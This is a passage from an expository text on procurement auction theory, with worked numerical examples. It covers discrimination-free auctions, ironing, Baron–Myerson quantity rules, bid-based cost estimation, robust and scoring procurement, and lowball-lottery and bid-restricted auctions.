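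Under one such rule, A and B each submit a bid between 0 and 100, and the lower bidder wins and is paid the other's bid. In addition, any firm whose rival bids below 20 receives 100 minus its own bid. In equilibrium, B never bids below 20, so A never gets this extra payment and bids its true cost. B bids 20 less than its cost (or 100 if its cost is above 120), because each 1 it takes off its bid gives it a 20% chance of receiving 1 more in extra payment. B therefore wins exactly when it would have won with the open advantage of 20, and the buyer's average payment is again 82.9.

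Under this rule, if A's cost is 50 and B's is 65, B bids 45, wins, and receives only 50, so it loses 15 on the job. If A bids 10 instead, B loses the auction but still receives 55. The rule would therefore violate a ban on charging or paying losing bidders, as well as a requirement that no bidder ever ends up with a loss. Deb and Pai showed that either restriction does limit discrimination.

*Imitation Perfection* (Mass, Fugger and colleagues, 2020) proposes a stricter test of equal treatment. After any auction, each bidder must have been able to get almost the same result as any other bidder by submitting almost the same bid. An auditor can check this by reading the rules, without estimating anyone's costs. A pay-as-bid tender passes, but a second-price auction fails because the winner is paid the lowest losing bid, while a rival who had slightly undercut the winner would have been paid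 only the winner's bid.

Under a rule that passes the test, two firms with the same cost and cost distribution expect the same profit in every equilibrium. When firms have different distributions, however, no such rule is efficient and none minimises the buyer's average payment, so a buyer who wants either result must give up this strong form of equal treatment.

Chen and Knyazev (2025), in *Optimal Discrimination-free Auctions*, looked for the best auction for a seller who may not discriminate. Their solution is a second-price auction in which the winner's reserve price depends on the losing bids. When bidders differ, it earns more than an auction with any fixed reserve. Losing bids can indicate who won. In the example of A and B, a losing report above 100 must come from B, so the buyer would know that A won.

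Firms may also disguise which group they belong to. With a cost of 50, A expects to gain 22.5 under the handicap, but it would expect to gain 38.5 if it could register as a second firm of B's type. California therefore required small firms to be independently owned, with fewer than 100 employees and average annual receipts of at most \$10 million. It also limited subcontracting and penalised abuse, and large rivals had their own reasons to report firms that falsely claimed to be small. Krasnokutskaya and Seim describe abuse as rare.

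Subcontracting needs limits because it can undo the scheme. If B wins at 70 and can hire A to do the work for 60, both make a profit of 10. Suppliers that expect such deals will bid differently, so McAfee and McMillan had to assume that the winner could not pass on the whole contract. They also noted that a firm's legal nationality may be the wrong test. If foreign firms are cheaper because wages are lower abroad, their local factories have costs like those of domestic firms, but if the reason is better technology, those factories keep the foreign firms' lower costs.

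### Ironing an irregular distribution

A buyer that cannot tell the types apart has to treat all suppliers' costs as draws from one mixed distribution, which may be irregular. Suppose one supplier in five has modern machinery and a cost uniform between 0 and 50, and the others have costs uniform between 50 and 100. The density is 0.004 below 50 and 0.016 above it. The virtual cost is $2c$ below 50 and $2c-37.5$ above, so it drops from 100 to 62.5 at 50.

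The drop occurs because the density is four times as high just above 50 as just below it. Above 50, the same small increase in the offer attracts four times as many additional suppliers, so the buyer gives up only a quarter as much rent per additional purchase.

The buyer would like to choose a supplier with cost 55 (virtual cost 72.5) over one with cost 45 (virtual cost 90). But a supplier could then improve its chances by reporting a higher cost, and Myerson's lemma rules out truthful payments for such a rule. Ironing finds the best rule that avoids this problem:

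1. For each probability $q$ from 0 to 1, find the price $c(q)$ that a single supplier would accept with probability $q$.
2. Plot the buyer's average spending at that price, $q\,c(q)$. The slope of this curve is the virtual cost, so the curve is convex (its slope never falls) if the distribution is regular.
3. Draw the largest convex curve that never rises above the first one. Where the first curve bulges upwards, the new one is a straight line.
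4. Use the slope of the new curve at $q$ as the ironed virtual cost of a supplier with cost $c(q)$.

Here the spending curve is $250q^2$ up to $q=0.2$, where the price is 50, and $37.5q + 62.5q^2$ after that. One straight line touches both parts from below. If its slope is $s$, it touches the first part where $500q = s$ and the second where $37.5 + 125q = s$. The tangents at these two points must meet the vertical axis at the same height, which requires the second $q$ to be twice the first. The line therefore has a slope of 75 and touches the curve at $q = 0.15$ and $q = 0.3$, where the prices are 37.5 and 56.25.

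| Supplier's cost | Virtual cost | Ironed virtual cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 37.5 | 0 to 75 | unchanged |
| 37.5 to 50 | 75 to 100 | 75 |
| 50 to 56.25 | 62.5 to 75 | 75 |
| 56.25 to 100 | 75 to 162.5 | unchanged |

The straight line represents a lottery over two prices. A buyer that offers a single price must offer 50 to buy with probability 0.2, and it spends 10 on average. If it instead offers 37.5 two-thirds of the time and 56.25 one-third of the time, it buys with the same probability but spends 9.4 on average.

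A buyer with one supplier and no quota to fill doesn't need the lottery, but can use ironing to find the best price to offer. If the job is worth 80, the original virtual cost equals 80 at two costs, 40 and 58.75. The ironed version equals 80 only at 58.75. Offering 58.75 gives the buyer an average surplus of 7.2, compared with 6.4 from offering 40. As the value of the job rises past 75, the best offer jumps from 37.5 to 56.25, so a price between those two is never the best offer.

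With two or more suppliers, the buyer treats all costs from 37.5 to 56.25 as tied. The original virtual costs in this range average 75, so the buyer loses nothing by treating these suppliers alike. It would prefer to favour the higher-cost suppliers among them, but no truthful rule can do that, and favouring the lower-cost ones would raise its average payment.

Myerson broke ties at random, but Bulow and Roberts pointed out that any fixed order, such as alphabetical, works just as well. Suppose one of two suppliers has priority and both have costs in the tied range. The supplier with priority wins and receives 56.25, the highest cost at which it would still have tied. The other would have won only by reporting less than 37.5, and would then have received 37.5. With a coin toss, the winner of a tie receives 56.25, and a supplier with a cost below the tied range whose rival is within it receives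 46.9, halfway between 37.5 and 56.25. The buyer's average payment is the same under both rules.

Ironing saves the buyer little in this example. If the buyer always purchases from one of two such suppliers, choosing the lower cost every time leads to an average payment of 78.7, and treating costs in the middle range as tied reduces it by 0.06. The gain can be larger when the quantity traded is fixed. Bulow and Roberts described a monopolist with 20 units to sell and an irregular demand curve. At a single price of 60, it earns 1,200. If it sells 15 units at 65 and offers the other 5 at 55 by lottery among the next 15 customers, it earns 1,250.

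## Choosing how much to buy when cost estimates are uncertain

A buyer of fuel or paper can buy less from a supplier that reports a high cost, while a buyer that needs one road resurfaced can only hire a supplier or reject it. Baron and Myerson worked out how a regulator facing a single firm should choose the quantity, and a government or company that buys from one supplier can use the same solution.

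Suppose the supplier can make any quantity at a constant cost of $c$ per unit, which only it knows. The buyer values $q$ units at $V(q)$, and each extra unit is worth less to it than the one before. Myerson's lemma still applies, so the quantity $q(c)$ must never rise with the reported cost. With $\varphi(c)$ again standing for virtual cost, the buyer's expected surplus is

$$E\big[V(q(c)) - \varphi(c)\,q(c)\big].$$

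The buyer can choose the best quantity separately for each cost. It should keep buying until one more unit is worth exactly the virtual cost:

$$V'(q(c)) = c + \frac{F(c)}{f(c)}.$$

The buyer chooses how much to buy by comparing value with virtual cost. If the cost distribution is regular, this quantity never rises with the supplier's cost, so there are payments that give suppliers no reason to misreport their costs. The same comparison determines the reserve price for a single job.

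### An example

Suppose the marginal value of the $q$th unit is $100-q$ and the supplier's cost per unit, $c$, is uniformly distributed between 20 and 50. The efficient quantity is $100-c$. The virtual cost is $2c-20$, so a buyer maximizing its expected surplus buys $120-2c$ units. A supplier with cost 20 sells 80 units under either rule, but a supplier with cost 50 sells 20 units instead of the efficient 50.

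The 21st unit from that last supplier would be worth about 80 to the buyer and cost 50 to make, so both could gain from trading it. But the buyer would then also have to pay every cheaper supplier more. Buying less from expensive suppliers cuts the cheapest supplier's rent from 1,950 to 1,500.

The buyer's average surplus rises from 1,250 to 1,400. Under the efficient rule, the buyer's surplus is 1,250 whatever the supplier's cost, because the supplier keeps all the gain from a lower cost.

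Instead of asking the supplier to report its cost, the buyer can offer to pay $60q - q^2/4 - 100$ for any quantity $q$ from 20 to 80. This comes to 1,000 for 20 units, 2,275 for 50 and 3,100 for 80. Each extra unit earns the supplier $60 - q/2$, so it adds units until this amount falls to its unit cost $c$, which happens at $q = 120 - 2c$.

### When the supplier's profit counts

A government may give the supplier's profit some weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, where its own surplus has a weight of 1. If $u(c)$ is the supplier's rent, the government maximises the average of

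$$V(q(c)) - c\,q(c) - (1-\alpha)\,u(c).$$

Rent now matters only in the proportion $1-\alpha$, so the rule becomes

$$V'(q(c)) = c + (1-\alpha)\frac{F(c)}{f(c)}.$$

This is the efficient rule when $\alpha = 1$ and the earlier one when $\alpha = 0$. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the government in the example buys $110 - 1.5c$ units from a supplier with cost $c$, so it buys 35 units if the cost is 50.

In Baron and Myerson's original setting, the firm sells to the public and $100-q$ is the demand curve. If $\alpha = 0$, the regulator sets the price equal to the virtual cost. A firm with cost 20 charges 20 and collects 1,600 from customers, but it must receive 3,100 in total, so the regulator adds a subsidy of 1,500. A firm with cost 50 charges 80, also collects 1,600, and pays 600 of it in tax.

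The law may forbid such subsidies. Wei and Zou (2025), in *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, cite a ferry operator serving Corsica that had to repay €220 million in illegal state aid. They study a regulator that can tax the firm but not subsidise it, and so cannot pay a low-cost firm to set a low price. In many cases, the best policy is to leave prices below a benchmark untaxed and tax higher prices at increasing rates. In some markets, the regulator does best not to intervene.

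### Several suppliers and a variable quantity

*Auctioning Supply Contracts* (Chen, 2007) extended the problem to competing suppliers whose unit costs come from the same regular distribution. The buyer should buy only from the lowest-cost supplier, until marginal value equals that supplier's virtual cost. In the example, the buyer still buys $120-2c$ units, where $c$ is now the lowest cost.

To achieve this, the buyer announces a payment schedule and auctions the right to supply under it. The supplier that bids the highest up-front fee pays it and then chooses how much to deliver. Suppose two suppliers have costs of 30 and 40 per unit, and the buyer uses the schedule above. The contract is worth 800 to the first supplier and 300 to the second. In an ascending auction, the first wins for a fee of 300, delivers 60 units for 2,600 and keeps a profit of 500, compared with 800 if it had no rival.

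The best schedule doesn't depend on the number of suppliers, since competition affects only the fee. The buyer's average surplus is 1,900 with two suppliers and 2,180 with three. The buyer can also use any standard auction format to sell the contract.

Chen describes an earlier solution by Dasgupta and Spulber that gives the buyer the same average surplus but is harder to use. Suppliers bid quantities, and the one offering the most wins. The buyer must use sealed bids and know how many suppliers there are, and it may have to pay less for a larger quantity.

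Chen's auction resembles the retail practice of "slotting allowances", in which manufacturers pay shops to stock a product and sometimes manage the inventory themselves. Estimates put these fees at \$6–9 billion a year. Some researchers think manufacturers use them to signal confidence in a new product or to share the retailer's risk. Chen's theory suggests they may also result from competition for shelf space, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

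A buyer could also fix the quantity first and then look for the cheapest supplier. With two suppliers in the example, the buyer would then do best by ordering about 61 units and refusing any price above about 45 per unit. Its average surplus would be 1,806, which is 5% less than with Chen's auction. *Simple Auctions for Supply Contracts* found that a modified version of the usual open descending auction for a fixed quantity removes this loss. Suppliers already know the open descending format, and the modified version also works when their cost distributions differ.

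### Estimating the cost distribution from bids

The buyer needs to know $F$ to use any of these rules. It may have records of earlier tenders, but if winners were paid what they bid, those bids include a markup over cost. *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions* (Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong, 2000) shows how to remove the markup without assuming a particular formula for the distribution. The paper covers auctions in which bidders buy, but the method is easy to adapt to auctions in which they sell.

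Let $G$ be the distribution of one supplier's bid and $g$ its density. Against $n-1$ rivals, a supplier with cost $c$ that bids $b$ expects to gain $(b-c)(1-G(b))^{n-1}$. If it raises its bid slightly, it earns more when it wins but wins less often. At the best bid these effects cancel, which gives

$$c = b - \frac{1-G(b)}{(n-1)\,g(b)}.$$

The cost is private, but the analyst can estimate everything on the right from the bids:

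1. Collect all the bids from similar tenders with the same number of bidders.
2. Estimate $G(b)$ as the share of bids at or below $b$, and estimate $g$ by smoothing the data.
3. Put each bid through the formula to recover a cost.
4. Treat the recovered costs as a sample from $F$.

In the road tender with three suppliers, bids were uniform between 33.3 and 100. For a bid of 73.3, $1-G$ is 0.4 and $g$ is 0.015, so the markup is $0.4/(2\times 0.015) = 13.3$. Subtracting it from the bid gives 60, which is the supplier's true cost.

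The calculation is most vulnerable to errors in the density estimate. If smoothing overstated $g$ by a quarter, the estimated markup would be 10.7 and the estimated cost 62.7. The buyer then needs a second density, $f$, to calculate virtual costs. Luo and Wan reduced this problem with an estimator that doesn't require choosing how much to smooth. It relies on the fact that suppliers with higher costs bid higher, and they tried it on Californian highway tenders.

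The method also assumes that suppliers bid in equilibrium, care only about average profit, have independent private costs from one distribution, and know how many rivals they have. If the supplier that bid 73.3 had believed it faced one rival instead of two, the same bid would imply a cost of 46.7. Firms that never bid leave no data, so Ma and colleagues also had to estimate how likely each potential bidder was to enter.

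The assumption of private costs can fail when firms are unsure what a job will cost. The winner then tends to be the firm that underestimated the cost most, and sensible bidders allow for this by bidding higher. The formula removes only the markup that comes from competition, so it would count that caution as part of the firm's cost. Somaini, in *Identification in Auction Models with Interdependent Costs*, showed that an analyst can still recover the firms' costs with data on something that shifts them, such as distance from the site. Somaini also found signs of this caution in Michigan's procurement auctions.

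Baron and Myerson's rule for buying from a single supplier requires a probability distribution of the supplier's costs. A buyer is least likely to have good data on this when there is only one supplier, because there are no competing bids to analyse. It has to borrow a distribution from other markets or rely on its engineers' judgement.

### What a wrong distribution does

If the buyer assumes the wrong cost distribution, suppliers still report their true costs and the error harms only the buyer, as it does with a reserve price. This is why Myerson gave auctioneers the usual "garbage-in, garbage-out" warning.

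Suppose the buyer in the example assumes costs between 20 and 50, but they are actually uniform between 35 and 50. Its average surplus under the Baron–Myerson rule is 1,175, compared with about 1,288 if it had used the right distribution. The buyer would have done better even without assuming any distribution, by offering 2,500 for exactly 50 units. Every supplier would accept that offer, so the buyer's surplus would always be 1,250.

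*Robust Procurement* (Mishra, Patil and Pavan, 2026) studies a compromise in which an expert designs the contract using a best estimate of costs, but needs approval from an authority that doesn't trust the estimate. The authority approves only mechanisms with the best achievable worst-case result. From these, the expert picks the one with the best average result according to the estimate. A buyer that doubts its own estimate could follow the same two steps.

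In the example, no mechanism can guarantee more than 1,250. If the cost is 50, the entire gain from trade is at most 1,250, and reaching it requires buying the efficient 50 units and leaving the supplier no rent. An approved mechanism must therefore buy 50 units at a cost of 50. Since quantity can't rise with cost, it must buy at least 50 units from every cheaper supplier too. The expert's best choice is the Baron–Myerson quantity with a floor:

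$$q(c) = \max\{120-2c,\; 50\}.$$

The floor takes effect at a cost of 35, where $120-2c$ reaches 50. It raises the cheapest supplier's rent to 1,725.

| Rule | Units bought at cost 50 | Rent at cost 20 | Buyer's average surplus | Buyer's lowest surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 50 | 1,950 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Baron–Myerson | 20 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 800 |
| Baron–Myerson with a floor | 50 | 1,725 | 1,325 | 1,250 |

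The averages assume that the uniform distribution is correct. Planning to buy less if the supplier's cost is high reduces the rent the buyer pays only when the cost turns out to be lower. If high costs are more common than the buyer thought, the buyer gives up valuable units and saves little rent.

The floor lowers the buyer's average surplus by 75 and leaves the buyer better off only if the supplier's cost is above about 41. Mishra and colleagues also consider a buyer who accepts a fraction of the best guarantee. Accepting 90% in this example lowers the floor to about 34 units and raises the average surplus to 1,392. The buyer still gets at least 1,125, and the protection costs only about 8 on average instead of 75, which looks like a much better bargain.

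### When the value is uncertain too

The buyer may also have overestimated how much it needs. The error doesn't matter if the buyer can adjust the order once it learns the true value, but Mishra and colleagues assume that it can't. The worst case may then involve a low-cost supplier, because the buyer orders a large quantity from it and also pays it a large rent.

Suppose the expert still expects a marginal value of $100-q$, but the authority thinks it could be as low as $90-q$. The efficient quantity in the worst case is 40, so the floor falls to 40 and the best guarantee falls to 800. The Baron–Myerson rule with this floor just meets the guarantee.

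If the marginal value could be as low as $80-q$, the floor would be 30 and the best guarantee 450. But with a supplier of cost 20, the buyer could be left with a surplus of only 75, having paid 3,125 for 80 units worth 3,200. To win approval, the expert has to buy less than the Baron–Myerson quantity from suppliers with costs between 20 and 45, which also lowers the rent of the cheapest suppliers. Doubts about value can therefore reduce purchases from suppliers in the middle, whereas doubts about costs lead to larger purchases from expensive ones.

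If the supplier sells to the public, a regulator can set its price and let customers decide the quantity. The best approved price is the virtual cost, capped at the highest possible cost, which is 50 in the example. Setting prices and setting quantities give the same guarantee but different average results under the expert's estimate. When marginal value could be as low as $90-q$, setting quantities yields 1,378 on average and setting prices yields 1,325, because the price cap leads high-cost suppliers to sell 50 units instead of 40. Setting prices works better when demand is very uncertain and the markups $F/f$ are small, because the quantity then adjusts to demand.

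### Paying a share of the value

*Procurement without Priors* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2025) objects that worst-case rules depend too heavily on the highest cost the buyer considers possible. A supplier with a cost of 51 would refuse every offer under the floor rule in the example, and the buyer would get nothing. The buyer could allow for higher costs, but the guarantee then shrinks, reaching zero if the cost could be 100.

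One proposal is to judge a mechanism by its competitive ratio, a measure from computer science. Here, it is the share of the possible gains from trade that the buyer is sure to get. The measure applies equally to large and small purchases, so an agency can use one policy for both.

If $V(q) = q^\sigma/\sigma$, with $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, and unit cost is constant, the best mechanism by this measure pays the supplier a fraction $\sigma$ of the delivery's value to the buyer. With $\sigma = 1/2$, the buyer pays half the value and gets exactly half of the possible gains, whatever the cost. As $\sigma$ approaches 1, the buyer's share of the possible gains falls towards $1/e$, or 37%. If unit costs may also rise with quantity, the best payment with $\sigma = 1/2$ is 41% of the value, and the buyer is guaranteed 41% of the possible gains.

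The proof of optimality doesn't cover the running example, which has a different value function, but the buyer can still pay a constant share of the value. If it pays 62%, it gets at least 53% of the possible gains at every cost from 20 to 50. The plain Baron–Myerson rule also guarantees 53%, but adding the floor lowers the guarantee to 46%, because the floor leaves so much rent to the lowest-cost supplier. A buyer that judges rules by this guarantee therefore has no reason to add the floor if it trusts the range of costs.

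Paying a share does poorly in the case the floor was designed for. If the cost is 50, the buyer's surplus is 664, compared with 1,250 under the floor rule. But a supplier with a cost of 51 would still deliver about 18 units if paid a share. A buyer that is confident about the highest possible cost but not about the probabilities has good reason to use a floor, while one that can't put a limit on costs is safer paying a share.

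## Buying when quality matters as well as price

The mechanisms so far do not account for differences in quality between suppliers. When quality differs, a buyer that chooses by price may end up with cheap, poor work. The buyer's options depend on whether it can write quality into the contract, whether it can check quality after delivery, and how quality relates to cost.

### When the contract can specify quality

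Highway agencies often care how long a repair takes as well as what it costs. Contractors can work faster by hiring extra labour, and a contract can easily specify a completion date. In a **scoring auction**, the buyer announces a formula that turns each offer of quality $q$ at price $p$ into a score, such as $s(q) - p$, and the highest score wins. In *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, Che (1993) compared several ways of setting the final terms. In a first-score auction, the winner delivers the quality it offered at its offered price, while in a second-score auction, its final quality and price only have to match the second-highest score.

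Suppose a contractor can save $q$ days on a long project. The $q$th day saved is worth $100-q$ to the buyer, and each contractor has a private cost $c$ per day saved. If the buyer uses its own valuation as the formula, $s(q) = 100q - q^2/2$. A contractor with $c=30$ gets its best score by offering 70 days, because each day up to the 70th adds more to the score than it costs. If it charges only its cost of 2,100, it scores 2,450. A rival with $c=40$ offers 60 days and scores 1,800 at cost. In a second-score auction, the first contractor wins, charges 2,750 (which lowers its score to 1,800) and makes a profit of 650.

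Both contractors do best by offering to work at cost. The number of days that gives a contractor its highest score is the same whatever profit it wants to make, so it has to choose only its score. The score it can reach at cost corresponds to a bidder's value in an ordinary second-price auction, and the same proof applies.

The buyer can do better with the formula $s(q) = 60q - q^2/4$. Choosing the number of days is the same problem as choosing a quantity, so if $c$ is uniform between 20 and 50, the buyer again wants $120-2c$ days, and this formula leads the winner to offer that number. The winner now offers 60 days and charges 2,300, which leaves the buyer a surplus of 1,900 instead of 1,800. Averaged over all possible costs, the surplus is 1,900 instead of 1,825. The winner gets the same terms in Chen's auction for supply contracts, after paying its fee.

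The better formula credits the 40th day at 40, although it is worth 60 to the buyer. Che proved that the best formula always underrewards quality in this way, provided the buyer can commit to it. That condition matters because, once the auction is over, ten more days would be worth 350 to the buyer and cost the winner only 300, so both would like to renegotiate. Contractors that expect renegotiation will bid differently.

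### Suppliers with two private costs

Contractors also have different fixed costs, because of their materials and existing commitments. In *Procurement when price and quality matter*, Asker and Cantillon (2010) worked out the buyer's best mechanism when each supplier privately knows both its fixed cost and its cost per unit of quality, and each cost can be either high or low. Unlike the best mechanism when only the unit cost is private, this one depends on the number of suppliers, and no simple auction format produces it.

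A supplier can now lie about its fixed cost, its cost of quality, or both, and the buyer has to work out which lies it needs to discourage. Suppose quality $q$ is worth $300\sqrt{q}$, a unit of quality costs 100 or 200, the fixed cost is 100 or 190, and all four combinations are equally likely. A supplier with a high fixed cost and cheap quality can create a surplus of 35, compared with 12.5 for one with a low fixed cost and expensive quality. But if the buyer hires the first supplier and covers its fixed cost of 190, a supplier with both costs low can claim the same fixed cost and keep the extra 90. Subtracting this rent from the first supplier's surplus leaves the buyer with −55. The best mechanism therefore gives the supplier with expensive quality a better chance of winning than an efficient mechanism would.

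A scoring auction can't reproduce this solution exactly. A supplier's fixed cost doesn't affect which quality gives it the best score, so two suppliers with the same unit cost always offer the same quality. The optimal mechanism usually requires lower quality from the one with the higher fixed cost.

Asker and Cantillon used the gap between the optimal mechanism and the best efficient auction as their benchmark, because it is the most a buyer can gain by being strategic. In their simulations, the best scoring auction captured more than two-thirds of that gap on average. A percentage of the buyer's total surplus would have been less informative, because changing the assumed value of the contract can make that percentage look large or small.

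The share was below average in some cases, falling to about 20% in the working-paper version of *Procurement when Price and Quality Matter* (Asker and Cantillon, 2006). Scoring auctions did worst when suppliers with low fixed costs tended to have higher costs of providing quality. The buyer also needs detailed knowledge of costs to find the best formula. A cruder formula that credited quality at 95% of its true value captured only 14% to 38% of the gap when fixed costs differed little, but much more when they differed enough for the formula to change who won.

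Even so, the alternatives look worse. Asker and Cantillon (2008) had already found that scoring auctions do better than price-only auctions with a minimum quality, and better than "beauty contests", in which the buyer doesn't announce how it will compare offers. In simulations, bargaining with one supplier at a time, without the option of going back to an earlier one, often left the buyer with less than a plain efficient auction did, even though the buyer had all the bargaining power. Letting the buyer return to one supplier after the talks had failed improved its results considerably.

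### When cheap suppliers tend to be worse

Enforceable contracts leave out many aspects of quality. For example, nobody may know how reliable custom software is until years after the buyer has paid for it. If the low-cost suppliers are the ones using poor materials and unskilled labour, a price auction selects them. Manelli and Vincent (1992), in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, observed that such auctions typically deliver the lowest-quality object on offer.

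Let $v(c)$ be what the buyer expects the work of a supplier with cost $c$ to be worth. By the same derivation as for virtual cost, the buyer's expected surplus is the average of

$$w(c) = v(c) - c - \frac{F(c)}{f(c)}$$

over the suppliers it selects. When $v$ is constant and the distribution is regular, $w$ falls as cost rises, and the buyer wants the cheapest supplier. But when $v$ rises quickly enough, $w$ rises too, and the buyer would prefer an expensive supplier. Myerson's lemma rules out any truthful mechanism that acts on this preference.

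If $w$ rises over the whole range, the buyer does best to ignore costs altogether. In *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, Manelli and Vincent (1995) derived the exact conditions under which an auction is optimal. They also derived the conditions under which the buyer should instead make a take-it-or-leave-it offer to each supplier in turn. When $w$ rises throughout and the job is worth buying, the buyer offers the highest possible cost and the first supplier accepts. The buyer pays a high price but avoids selecting for poor work.

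Asking suppliers directly about their quality doesn't help if nobody can verify their answers. A supplier's profit depends on its payment and its cost, so it will claim whichever quality the buyer rewards most.

### The lowball lottery

In many cases $w$ rises at first and then falls. Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2022), in *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns*, found the best mechanism for this situation. In an example of theirs, rescaled here, two suppliers have costs uniform between 0 and 100, and $v(c) = 4c - c^2/50$:

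| Supplier's cost | Value to the buyer | Virtual cost | Net gain $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 87.5 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 50 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| 75 | 187.5 | 150 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The buyer would most like a supplier with a cost of 50. It wants competition among suppliers with costs above 50, where a lower cost is an advantage, but not among those with costs below 50.

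The **lowball lottery auction** is a reverse second-price auction in which suppliers may not bid below a floor price or above a reserve price, and the buyer breaks ties at random. In the example the best floor is 75, and the buyer needs no reserve because $w$ is never negative. If the costs are 40 and 60, both suppliers bid 75 and a coin toss decides which of them does the job for 75. If the costs are 60 and 90, the first supplier bids 75, wins and receives 90. If the costs are 80 and 90, the first supplier also wins and receives 90.

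Each supplier's dominant strategy is to bid its cost, or the floor if its cost is lower. If the floor is 75, a supplier with a cost of 40 would like to undercut a rival bidding 75, but the rules don't allow it, and bidding more than 75 would only reduce its chance of winning.

The floor can be found by ironing, which here means setting it at the cost where $w$ equals its average over all lower costs. That cost is 75, where both are 37.5. If the floor were lower, some suppliers whose net gain was above that average would still compete, and would lose to cheaper and worse ones. If it were higher, the lottery would include expensive suppliers that contribute less than the average.

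| Floor | Buyer's average surplus | Suppliers' average profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (second-price auction) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 75 | 36.8 | 40.4 | 77.2 |
| 100 (pure lottery) | 33.3 | 50 | 83.3 |

A government that cared as much about suppliers' profits as about its own gains would choose the pure lottery here. The buyer prefers a lower floor because the lottery would raise the prices it pays.

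Finding more suppliers can hurt a buyer with this problem, although it helps when quality is equal. Without a floor, the buyer's average surplus in the example falls from 33.3 with two suppliers to 30 with three and 15.2 with ten, because the lowest bidder is increasingly likely to be one of the worst suppliers. With the floor at 75, the surplus rises slightly, from 36.8 with two suppliers to 37.4 with three. The best floor doesn't depend on the number of suppliers.

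A buyer that prefers an open format can lower the price gradually until only one supplier remains or the price reaches the floor. If several suppliers remain at the floor, the buyer chooses one by lot. In another version, the buyer pays the winner its own bid, but the right minimum bid then changes with the number of bidders.

### Average-bid rules and Italian public works

Governments already try to protect themselves from very low bids. Some reject any bid far below an engineer's estimate. Under average-bid rules, which Italy has used for public works, the authority discards bids that are extreme compared with the others. An earlier example showed that rejecting low bids can make truthful payments impossible. Lopomo and colleagues describe another weakness, using a simplified rule that discards the highest and lowest bids and gives the contract to the lowest remaining bidder.

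Suppose every supplier bids 100. A supplier that bids anything else becomes either the highest or the lowest bidder, and the authority throws its bid out. No supplier gains by deviating, so this is an equilibrium. A common bid of 120 or 150 is an equilibrium for the same reason, and only a separate reserve protects the authority against such prices. At a common bid of 100, the buyer in the example gets 33.3 on average, no more than from a pure lottery. By contrast, the lowball lottery with three or more bidders has essentially one equilibrium when its reserve is below the highest possible cost.

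Research by Decarolis, which Lopomo and colleagues cite, found that Italian firms bid extremely close together under the average-bid rule, so the winner was close to random. But delays and cost overruns tended to be smaller than when the contract went to the lowest bidder, which fits the idea that the lowest bidders do worse work.

Lopomo and colleagues used Decarolis's data to estimate how much the Italian government would have gained from a lowball lottery compared with the first-price auctions it held. They had an estimated distribution of firms' costs and records of the winners' delays and overruns. They didn't know how strongly a firm's cost was linked to its quality, so they repeated the calculation for a range of strengths. With the strongest link, the best floor raised the government's surplus by 15%. With a link about half as strong, the gain was around 2.5%, and with no link an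 ordinary auction was already optimal.

The true gain could therefore be anywhere in that range, and the percentages also depend on the assumed value of a road delivered on time. Lopomo and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration of the method, not as policy advice. Firms' profits would also have risen, so a government adopting the floor would have to defend paying contractors more for better work that it expects but can't promise.

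### Allowing bids only in certain ranges

A single floor works when $w$ rises and then falls. *Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2026) solves the problem for any $w$ that changes direction a finite number of times. The best mechanism is then a **bid-restricted auction**, in which suppliers may bid only within certain intervals. A supplier whose cost falls in a gap between intervals bids the lowest permitted amount above that cost. The lowest bid wins, and ties are broken at random.

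In Zhang's example, the buyer needs a machine that earns money until it breaks down, and more expensive machines last longer. With costs rescaled to run from 0 to 100, a machine that costs $c$ to make is worth $10{,}000/(133-c)$. Raising the cost adds little value at first but increasingly more as machines get more expensive, so the net gain $w$ falls from 75 at a cost of 0 to about 17 at a cost of 62, then climbs to 103 at a cost of 100.

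With two suppliers whose costs are uniformly distributed, the buyer should allow only bids from 0 to 34.6 or of exactly 100. Suppliers with very low costs then compete on price, and all the others enter a lottery. The buyer's average surplus is 44.8, compared with 41.3 in a second-price auction and 39.4 in a pure lottery. A floor price alone can't improve on the second-price auction here, because the suppliers that shouldn't compete on price are at the top of the cost range.

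The gap gives suppliers an incentive to underbid that they don't have in a lowball lottery. Suppose both suppliers have costs above 34.6, so both bid 100. One with a cost of 50 wins half the time and gains 25 on average. If it bid 34 instead, it would win for certain, and a second-price rule would pay it 100, for a gain of 50. Zhang's auction removes this incentive by paying a winner in this position only 67.3. The supplier would then gain only 17.3 by bidding 34, so it does better to bid 100. The payment follows from the formula for split awards. If the low bidder raised its report, its chance of winning would fall from 1 to one half at 34.6 and from one half to zero at 100, and the average of those two prices is 67.3.

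The earlier mechanisms are special cases of this one. If $w$ always falls, the single interval starts at the lowest cost, which gives the second-price auction with a reserve. If $w$ always rises, the only permitted bid is the highest cost, which gives Manelli and Vincent's random choice. If $w$ rises and then falls, the single interval starts at a floor, as in the lowball lottery. Zhang also covers a government that gives some weight to suppliers' profits but must not lose money on average. Such a government may need to draw its reserve price at random.

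To place the gaps correctly, the buyer has to know how value changes with cost. This is hard when the buyer can't observe quality, and getting the shape of the curve right matters more when the auction has more intervals. Records of how past contracts turned out would help, as they did for Italy, but they mostly describe the firms that won.

### When the buyer can check after delivery

If the buyer can measure quality after delivery, it can ask suppliers to state their quality and refuse to pay those that exaggerated. Hu, Wainwright and Bates designed such a mechanism for buying data. The buyer wants to estimate some quantity from samples. Suppliers differ in their cost per sample and in the variance of their data, and data with a higher variance are less informative.

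Hu and colleagues begin with a buyer that knows each supplier's variance and wants to minimise its payment plus a penalty for error. The penalty is an accuracy weight times the variance divided by the number of samples. The mechanism scores each supplier by multiplying its reported cost by its variance, which gives the price of a unit of information. The lowest score wins. For each sample, the buyer pays the winner the runner-up's score divided by the winner's variance, and it orders the number of samples that is best for it at that price.

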